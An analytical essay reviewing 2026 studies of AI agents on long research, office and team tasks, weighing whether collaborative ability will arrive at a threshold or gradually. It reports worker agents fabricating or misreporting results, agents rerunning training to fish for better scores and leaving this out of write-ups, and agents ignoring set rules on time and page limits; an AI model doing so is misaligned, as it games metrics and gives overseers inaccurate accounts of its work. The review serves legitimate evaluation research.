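In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observed planning, dividing work and revising in the same runs. They gave agents the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI use and computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

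They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. But much of the work had gone well. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own early approaches.

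Delegation caused little trouble either. Worker agents invented or misreported results five times, and the manager agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five.

The agents planned sensibly but didn't keep to their plans. The one studying personas set aside 42 hours to explore different methods, then settled on one after five hours. The other considered six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours, mostly after small experiments on artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left but never fundamentally changed direction again. It wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

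The study was small, with only five runs, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. But they repeated one project with a different model and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, and saw most of the same failures. The exception was that this agent used up its budget in just over two days and could do nothing for the remaining time, nearly 100 hours.

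### Noticing a failure and responding to it

Changing course involves at least two abilities, noticing that an approach has failed and finding a better one. The agents in this study had help with the first from a separate AI reviewer, which read each draft and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including that an agent had picked its examples by hand. The agents responded by adding caveats, narrowing their claims, rerunning experiments and adding checks. Neither abandoned its approach and started again, although each could have given the question to a new agent with an empty memory.

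AI systems therefore seem much better at small revisions than at large ones. Early GPT-4 agents often repeated an action that wasn't working, but later models had largely stopped doing this by the end of 2024. Giving up on a week's work is harder, because no single error message shows that the whole approach is wrong.

Two features of the study may exaggerate the problem. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead. The reviewer also rejected every draft, so nobody can tell whether it could recognise good research. If it would have rejected any draft, an agent would be right to ignore it.

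Agents can also give up on a good approach too soon. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a method of post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from large amounts of text. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen that method, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

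GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for how much its own method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. When their ideas didn't work, both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up.

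A newer model, Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in its training data. It started to build the method but dropped it after several poor results. This agent should have persisted, whereas the agents writing papers should have started again. Instructing agents to change direction more readily would correct the paper-writing agents' mistake but make Fable 5.1's more common. In both cases the agents seem to have misjudged how much they could learn from a few experiments.

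Agents with poor judgement don't always cheat in this way. Kirgis and colleagues looked for such cheating and found no significant cases. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The difference may be because Owen and Bye's agents were trying to raise a score, which can rise by luck, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to satisfy a reviewer.

Similar weaknesses appear in ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to see any need to revise.

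*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of these tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It misread these failures as evidence about the models' abilities and presented them as a key finding. A colleague reading that conclusion might cancel a promising project because the token limit was set too low.

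### Which failures grow with the length of a task?

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and classified the failures. They lengthened a task by inserting steps that no agent could skip, or by joining several tasks into one. Models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families made more than 3,100 attempts.

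The researchers defined seven types of failure, and one failed run could show several of them. Four types occur on short and long tasks alike:

- missing a change in the environment
- misunderstanding the instructions
- making a false assumption
- planning badly

The other three occur mainly on long tasks. An agent may lose information that no longer fits in its working memory, or build all its later work on an early mistake. It may also overlook an instruction that is still in its memory. For example, an agent told never to touch the payments part of a database may much later propose deleting an index there.

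An AI judge labelled the runs. To check the method, two experts independently labelled the same 40 failures. Their agreement was 0.61 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge's agreement with one of the experts was higher, at 0.84. The labels are therefore good enough to show broad patterns but not small differences.

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. This is plausible, but their main breakdown of the labels shows only that these failures are common, because it compares the four kinds of task rather than short tasks with long ones.

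Success rates held up while tasks were only slightly longer, then fell sharply. The fall came almost at once for simulated robots and very early for websites, but later for databases and operating systems. These results track the same model as tasks get longer, so they don't show that ability jumps from one model to the next. A steep fall does mean that a slightly better model could go from failing a given task to completing it. But because the fall comes at different lengths in different kinds of work, these changes would come at different times. The main results are from two 2025 models, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, so current models probably get much further before they fail.

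A better scaffold might remove some of these failures. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviewed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that the scaffold often limits the length of task an agent can complete more than the model does. If so, a weak skill could catch up quickly without a new model. This seems more likely for memory than for judgement. Kirgis and colleagues had Fable 5 redesign their scaffold using records of earlier failures, but its changes didn't seem to fix the main problems. It based sweeping changes on a single example, much as the research agents had done.

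### Can notes replace months of experience?

Memory matters most on projects where agents must hand over to one another. A newcomer with good notes can easily take over a task such as fixing the next failing test, but other work depends on an understanding that someone has built up over months. Steven Byrnes, for example, spent a month or two thinking about a new kind of lidar and could then answer new questions about the design immediately.

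Suppose Byrnes had then left and a successor had taken over. The notes would cover the questions Byrnes had thought to write about. For any other question, the successor would need Byrnes's way of thinking, which might take another month or two to develop. If every successor stayed for only a week, nobody would ever develop it, however many people took a turn.

If this is right, teams of agents will probably be able to do the separate pieces of a project well long before they can manage the whole project. A worker agent can usually write one function from a description, but the manager agent has to foresee which parts of the project will affect one another. People seem to learn this largely by staying with a project. Planning and dividing work would then lag behind the skills that most tests measure.

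One reply is that AI systems may become unusually good at leaving and reading notes, since they can document far more than people would tolerate. People can pass on new ways of thinking in writing. Physics students learn from textbooks in months what took physicists decades to work out. But writing a good textbook takes great skill, and students need a lot of practice before they can use what they have read.

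A software fault gave Kirgis and colleagues an accidental test of handovers. It crashed the agents' sessions five times in one project and 14 times in the other, and each time the agent restarted with its project files and a short note about the error. The researchers saw no difference between the projects in the quality of the papers or the kinds of failure, so frequent restarts evidently weren't the main problem. But the two projects were on different questions and both papers were poor, so any harm from the extra restarts would have been hard to see.

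The same runs show a limit of written instructions. Both agents acknowledged the rules on exploration time at the start, then ignored them as the days passed. Both also exceeded the page limit, which alone would have disqualified their papers from the conference. Written warnings likewise don't help a successor that reads them and later disregards them.

The latest results on learning from experience are more encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI study from earlier in 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't improve at a complex board game even after 30 attempts, although they kept notes on what they had learned. Ou has since reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten games.

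That is a big change within a year, though comparing only older and newer models can make gradual progress look like a jump. Board games also make learning easier, because every game ends with a clear result and the next one follows the same rules. By contrast, a company builds its new shop software once, and may not find out for a year that an early decision was wrong. It is now harder to argue that AI models can't learn on the job at all, but we don't yet know how far this learning extends to work with slow or unclear feedback.

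### Is the gap closing?

A gap between two skills today doesn't show that they are improving at different speeds. Suppose agents can handle projects 16 times as long when a test can check the result as when a person has to judge it. If both lengths double every 3.6 months, projects without tests stay four doublings, or about 14 months, behind. If the length of projects without tests doubles only every 7.2 months, agents will need about 29 months to handle ones as long as the projects with tests they can handle now, and the delay will keep growing.

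Different AI abilities may be improving at different speeds. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI ability, all focused on programming and mathematics. Developers have trained models for these fields, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check. Redwood Research similarly thinks judgement is improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to act on long tasks.

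However, METR's November 2026 update covered tasks where feedback is slow or unclear, such as designing a new evaluation, and found that models were improving on those too. The lagging skills are therefore improving, but because these tasks are hard to score, it is hard to say whether models are improving on them as fast as on METR's other tasks.

A general capability score can't show whether planning, dividing work and revising improve together. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Hong found that Fable 5.2 did 17 percentage points better on Epoch AI's office tasks. If models with the same general ability differ this much on real work, the skills involved can't all be improving at the same rate.

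### One late threshold or several?

One way to interpret this unevenness is that the slowest skill will set a late threshold for everything. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to the automation of AI research. If AI does a share f of the work k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

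1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

With k = 100, automating half the work makes the job about twice as fast, automating 90% makes it nine times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 50 times as fast. The speed-up reaches 100 only when AI can do everything. The last tenth of the work adds far more speed than the first nine tenths. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If agents soon learned to do this well, the effect could be very large, because they would already be fast at the rest.

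The other interpretation is that uneven skills make any single threshold misleading, because different projects need different skills. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the latest models "jagged", meaning that they often match experts but still fall well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

A simple model shows how the two interpretations are related. Suppose three skills each rise from 10% to 90% reliability in a year along an S-shaped curve, and each starts rising a year after the one before. A project succeeds only if every skill it needs works. The last column assumes equal numbers of the three kinds of project.

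| Months | Success on projects that need only the first skill | Projects that need the first two | Projects that need all three | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 12 | 90% | 9% | 0% | 33% |
| 24 | 100% | 90% | 9% | 66% |
| 36 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 97% |

If all of a company's projects needed the three skills, almost all of them would fail for two years, and then the success rate would rise from 10% to 90% in about 12 months. With a mixture of projects, the company's success rate would rise steadily throughout.

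In the model, whether there is a threshold also doesn't depend much on whether the skills improve together. Even if all three rose at the same time, the success rate on the hardest projects would still take between nine and ten months to go from 10% to 90%. Uneven progress makes this change later but hardly more gradual. It also spreads out the dates at which different kinds of project become possible.

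So far, agents' record looks more like that of the company with a mixture of projects. They could translate a large program that came with its own tests before they could write an acceptable research paper, and they are also starting to succeed at Epoch AI's tasks one at a time. Hong, Burnham and Bye removed a basic chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

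A late common threshold is still possible if the remaining projects all require the same missing skill. The best candidate is judging what the evidence shows, which agents got wrong in both research projects, the search for a training method and Epoch AI's pilot experiment. If this is one general skill, improving it could bring many kinds of project within reach at about the same time. But good judgement may have to be learned separately in each field. Fable 5.1 could make a basic chart that Epoch AI would accept, but when it had to design a graphic from examples of the organisation's style, it included too much information for readers to follow.

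## What evidence would tell the two accounts apart?

The record of AI agents so far fits both accounts, because a team just below a threshold can look much like one that is improving by degrees. The table lists six tests that could tell the accounts apart. Most measure both the team's underlying ability and its results, to show whether any threshold is in the ability or in the results.

| Test | Threshold in the ability | Threshold in the effect | Gradual growth | Main confounder |
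|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure how much extra copies add for a series of models, on one family of tasks | The gain and the models' planning scores jump together | The gain jumps but planning scores rise smoothly | Both rise smoothly | Teams use more computation than single agents |
| 2. Find the shift length at which a human relay matches the AI (its decomposed time horizon), on projects of several sizes | The shift length leaps between two similar models | It rises smoothly, and newcomers catch up as fast on large projects as on small ones | It rises smoothly, and newcomers need longer on larger projects | AI may use written notes better than people do |
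| 3. Compare solo time and team time as predictors of AI success | Success jumps on projects with very different team times | Success follows team time, which stops growing beyond some project size | Success follows solo time, or a team time that keeps growing | Team time depends on how well someone runs the human team |
| 4. Put a stronger model in the manager role, then in the worker role | A slightly stronger manager writes far better plans, and success leaps | Its plans are only slightly better, but success leaps | Each stronger manager raises success a little | The manager may do some of the work itself |
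| 5. Leave agents alone on an open project and track progress per unit of computation | One model gets stuck and the next, with far better skills, keeps going | The same, but the next model's skills are only slightly better | Each model gets further before it slows or stops | Easy improvements run out for people too |
| 6. Change the requirements midway, or plant a flawed plan, and measure recovery | The share of setbacks that agents recover from jumps | That share rises smoothly, but the share of finished projects jumps | Both rise smoothly | Stronger agents may have more work to undo when the change comes |

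### Does the gain from extra copies jump?

Suppose the first test is run on three imaginary models with general capability scores of 100, 110 and 120. Testers give a thousand copies of each model the same total budget as a single copy, and measure how many times larger a project the thousand copies can finish. They also ask experts to judge 100 of each model's project plans.

| General score | Gradual growth | Threshold in the effect | Threshold in the ability |
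|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 times larger, 40 sound plans | 2 times larger, 40 sound plans | 2 times larger, 40 sound plans |
| 110 | 4 times larger, 50 sound plans | 4 times larger, 50 sound plans | 4 times larger, 50 sound plans |
| 120 | 8 times larger, 60 sound plans | 200 times larger, 60 sound plans | 60 times larger, 95 sound plans |

Results from the first two models can't show which column is right. At the third model, a gain of 8 continues the trend, while a gain of 60 or 200 breaks it (both of these larger figures are arbitrary). If the trend breaks, the change in sound plans shows which kind of threshold it is. If sound plans rose from 50 to 60, a small improvement in skill had a large effect, but if they rose from 50 to 95, the skill itself jumped.

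*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this test. It used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents have to rebuild a program they can run but whose code they can't read. Each team had a manager and up to five workers. Teams of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 0.4 to 4.1 points lower than a single agent on a 100-point scale. Teams of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 4 to 7 points higher than single agents when the teams had detailed instructions.

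This could be a step from no gain to a steady one, but four models from two companies are too few to show it. The teams also cost more than the single agents, about twice as much for Haiku and three to seven times as much for Sol. With only brief instructions, Opus 4.7 almost never delegated, and its teams gained nothing. A tester who improved the instructions between two models could therefore create a jump in the results by accident.

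The choice of tasks can also hide a gain. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation (2026)* compared single agents with pairs in which one agent planned and the other carried out the plan. The pairs did slightly better with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the advantage almost vanished with the stronger Opus 4.6. The tasks therefore have to include projects too large for any of the models to finish alone.

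A modest jump in ability would be hard to see even in a careful comparison, because much of the variation in performance remains unexplained. Kim and colleagues kept tools, instructions and computation the same across 260 combinations of models, teams and tasks, yet their formula explained only about 37% of the variation.

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, tested much larger teams, but with only one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave the agents six hours on each of the five hardest ProgramBench tasks. One agent passed 19% of the hidden tests on average, 8 agents passed 21%, 32 passed 27% and 128 passed 29%. On the task of rebuilding the document converter pandoc, the pass rate rose from 34% with one agent to 55% with 1,024. That is about two percentage points for each doubling of the team, and each doubling nearly doubled the computation.

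By contrast, the teams that Wang and colleagues tested did worse with 100 agents than with 64. Those teams ran a weaker model, so a stronger model may allow large teams to keep improving as they add agents. But their tasks and scaffold also differed. Running both models in both scaffolds on the same tasks would show which difference mattered.

A cheaper test would use small trials and the formula in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* to estimate the number of agents beyond which more add no independent evidence. Testers could repeat this for a series of similar models and see whether the limit disappears suddenly. However, this would measure how varied the agents' answers are, not how well the agents divide a project.

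### A step or a steep slope?

Public releases can't easily distinguish a threshold from a fast but gradual rise, because models come out months apart. Suppose a team's success rate rises along an S-shaped curve from 10% to 90% in six months. If one model comes out two months before the midpoint and the next two months after it, the public sees a jump from 19% to 81%.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent also had facts the others lacked. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

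The gap between 36% and 85% looks like a step, but Anthropic tested no model that fell between them. Counting how often a majority votes correctly also exaggerates differences between individual agents. If four agents vote independently, at least three vote correctly 31% of the time when each has a 50% chance of doing so, and 82% of the time when each has an 80% chance.

Developers could fill such gaps with checkpoints, versions of a model that they save during training. The next table continues the invented example, with a gain that rises from 4 to 200.

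| General score | Gain on a steep slope | Gain with a step |
|---|---|---|
| 110 (released) | 4 | 4 |
| 112 | 9 | 5 |
| 114 | 19 | 5 |
| 116 | 42 | 6 |
| 118 | 91 | 174 |
| 120 (released) | 200 | 200 |

Someone who tests only the released models sees the first and last rows, which are the same under both accounts. The accounts differ at the four checkpoints in between. Early checkpoints may not follow instructions well enough to work as agents, so testers might have to give each one the same short course of extra training. Results from a single training run could also be misleading, because in small models the timing of jumps varies from run to run. For the best models, usually only the developer has the checkpoints.

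Companies often change the scaffold along with the model, so testers should use the same scaffold for every model. But a shared scaffold can favour the model it was designed for. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did worse than an older model in Cursor's database experiment because the instructions didn't suit it. A better test would run each model twice, once in a common scaffold and once in a scaffold adapted to that model, with engineers spending the same amount of time on each adaptation. A jump that appears only with the adapted scaffolds doesn't come from the model alone.

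Testers also need to be careful about budgets when they compare models. If a new model costs half as much per token as an older one, the same budget in dollars buys twice as many tokens, and some of the new model's gain will come from the extra computation. Testers could report results for equal spending and for equal numbers of tokens.

It also helps if people say in advance what they expect, because otherwise either side can explain almost any result. People who expect a threshold can say that steady progress only means agents haven't reached it, and people who expect gradual growth can call a jump a steep slope. In a published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan suggests testing worldviews by listing what each one predicts, collecting data and judging which fits better. In the invented example, both sides could agree before testing the third model that a gain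 below 15 would count against a threshold at that level and a gain above 50 would count for one.

Cotra points out in the same conversation that live work is a poor measure of AI's progress. If people hand over every kind of software problem that AI can solve, they keep only the ones it can't, so AI's share of the remaining problems would stay low however much it improved. A fixed set of projects avoids this, as long as the solutions don't end up in training data.

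### Changing the manager and keeping the workers

Several research teams have tested different managers with the same workers. Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2026), in *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, gave 36 desktop tasks to a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, which completed 25% of them alone. It completed 33% with GPT-5.4 mini as manager and 58% with Claude Opus 4.6. Results with six other managers fell in between. When the researchers kept Opus 4.6 as manager and changed the workers, success ranged from 44% with the smallest model to 67% with the best one, so both roles mattered. Each task is worth almost three percentage points, so these results can't reveal a small jump.

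A good manager might help by supplying knowledge rather than by planning well. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by hiding part of each task from the manager and forbidding it to do any of the work. The study tested ten models as managers, with the same pool of workers, on eight kinds of task. Average scores ranged from 25 to 50, and each model in the ranking was within eight points of the next. An AI judge rated the managers lower on combining results than on dividing the task or assigning the pieces.

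*OrchBench (2026)* scores plans in a simulator, without using any workers. Much of the gap between a strong planner and a weak one came from handovers missing from the plans. When the researchers stopped penalising these omissions, the gap shrank considerably. If missing handovers are also common in larger projects, a model could improve steadily by omitting fewer of them.

Samway and colleagues kept GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model, as the worker and varied the manager. Replacing a Luna manager with Terra raised the team's score by 21%, and replacing Terra with Sol raised it by a further 15%. Replacing a Sol manager's Luna workers with Sol workers for the planning stage added only about 5%. But in the most efficient teams, the workers investigated the program while the manager wrote and tested the code, so a better manager was also a better programmer.

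These results favour the view that AI systems improve gradually at managing one team of workers. None of the experiments had managers directing other managers, which a team would need to keep advancing projects of any size.

### Changing the task halfway through

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how well agents change course. The researchers paused an agent partway through a programming task, saved its state, and let it finish twice from that point, once with no change and once after something important had changed, such as the goal or a colleague's code. Because both runs began from the same state, the researchers could separate the effect of the change from the difficulty of the task.

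All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67% to 25%. The next table shows how many of each system's successes remained after the change.

| System | Success without a change | Share of those successes that survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 26% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 24% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13% | 30% |

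GPT-6 Astra was five times as successful as Qwen3.8-27B on the unchanged tasks, but no better at preserving its successes when the tasks changed. Of the 17 systems, 15 preserved between 21% and 35% of their successes. The ability to cope with change therefore seems to have risen little with general programming skill. This could mean that a threshold lies ahead, or only that developers haven't trained much for this skill. The next few generations of models should be informative, because a jump would stand out from such similar results.

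However, the scoring could create a false jump because a run counts as successful only if it passes every check. In one case, a colleague added a feature while GPT-5.6 Sol was working. The agent first used the feature and later removed it. All 39 original tests passed, but the run failed because the colleague's work was gone. All 17 systems scored zero on two kinds of change, including evidence that had gone out of date. Zeros can't show whether newer systems are getting closer to success, so testers would need to give partial credit.

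*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in the same scaffold. Agents completed 40% of tasks when they received all the requirements at the start, 52% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64% when a simulated user also reported faults. Staging the requirements can thus help agents by letting them concentrate on one thing at a time. But only 15% of the stages that agents failed at first were fully correct after up to two corrections, although these were presumably the harder stages.

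Neither study planted a flawed plan. Testers could give some teams a plan whose parts can't fit together, then measure how much work each team does before replacing it. Koh and colleagues tested a related point by limiting how often a manager could change its plan. With no changes after the first plan, the team completed 28% of tasks. A limit of five changes raised this to 47%, and ten to 58%. More chances to revise brought more success, but this test used only one manager model.

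### Leaving agents alone

In early 2026 Cotra predicted on Planned Obsolescence that agents left in charge of AI research would get stuck within weeks. Anthropic has run shorter tests of this kind, with very different results on two projects. In one, 45 agents sharing a forum searched 15 open-source programs for security flaws. They kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, and missing one did not hinder the search for others. The stronger of the two models tested found 266.

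In the other project, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. With 80 agents, groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 batches of changes but merged few of them. Groups running newer models merged most of theirs. Those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely because each agent kept to its own files, while Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and merged it. Yet all the games were bad, so the dramatic improvement in merging came with little or no visible improvement in the games.

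Agents may also stop when they aren't stuck. Zhan and colleagues found that a single agent rarely kept working for the full six hours, so they told it to look for new work whenever it tried to finish. In team runs, they sent a similar reminder to any agent that had been idle for ten minutes. Researchers who run long tests should report how much prompting the agents needed, because reminding agents to keep working is part of what a human manager would do.

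A convincing test would run several similar models for at least a few weeks, with no human guidance and an outside measure of quality. It would also need a human team on the same project for comparison. If the human team also slows down as the project goes on, a slowdown among agents may only mean that the easy improvements have run out. The published experiments either are much shorter or let people change the instructions between runs.

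### Timing people in relays and teams

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to use human relays to measure an AI's decomposed time horizon. Cost may be one reason. Suppose a project takes one person 200 hours and each newcomer needs three hours to catch up. By the earlier relay formula, the project would take a total of 800 hours with four-hour shifts, 320 with eight-hour shifts, 246 with 16-hour shifts and 216 with 40-hour shifts. Running one relay at each shift length would take about 1,580 hours, or $158,000 at $100 an hour, and testers would need several of each.

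Even before any AI took part, the relays would show how catching-up time grows with the size of a project.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the time a task takes one person or the time it takes a team better predicts AI success. The nearest work is *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems (2026)*, which measured how much faster AI teams finished programming tasks as the teams grew. In different versions of the tasks, 90%, 50% or 20% of the work could run in parallel, which under Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 10, 2 and 1.25 times respectively. Teams generally gained more on the more parallel tasks, though the results varied between models. But the researchers divided the work in advance and timed only AI agents, not people.

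A direct test would need projects in which the time one engineer would take and the time a team would take vary separately. Two projects might each take one engineer a year, while a good team of ten could finish one in two months and the other in eight. If team time is the better guide, AI should succeed more often on the two-month project. Testers could then add a project that would take one engineer ten years but that a larger team could also finish in two months. If AI succeeded on it as often as on the one-year project with the same team time, the amount of work would no longer be affecting success, at least over that range.
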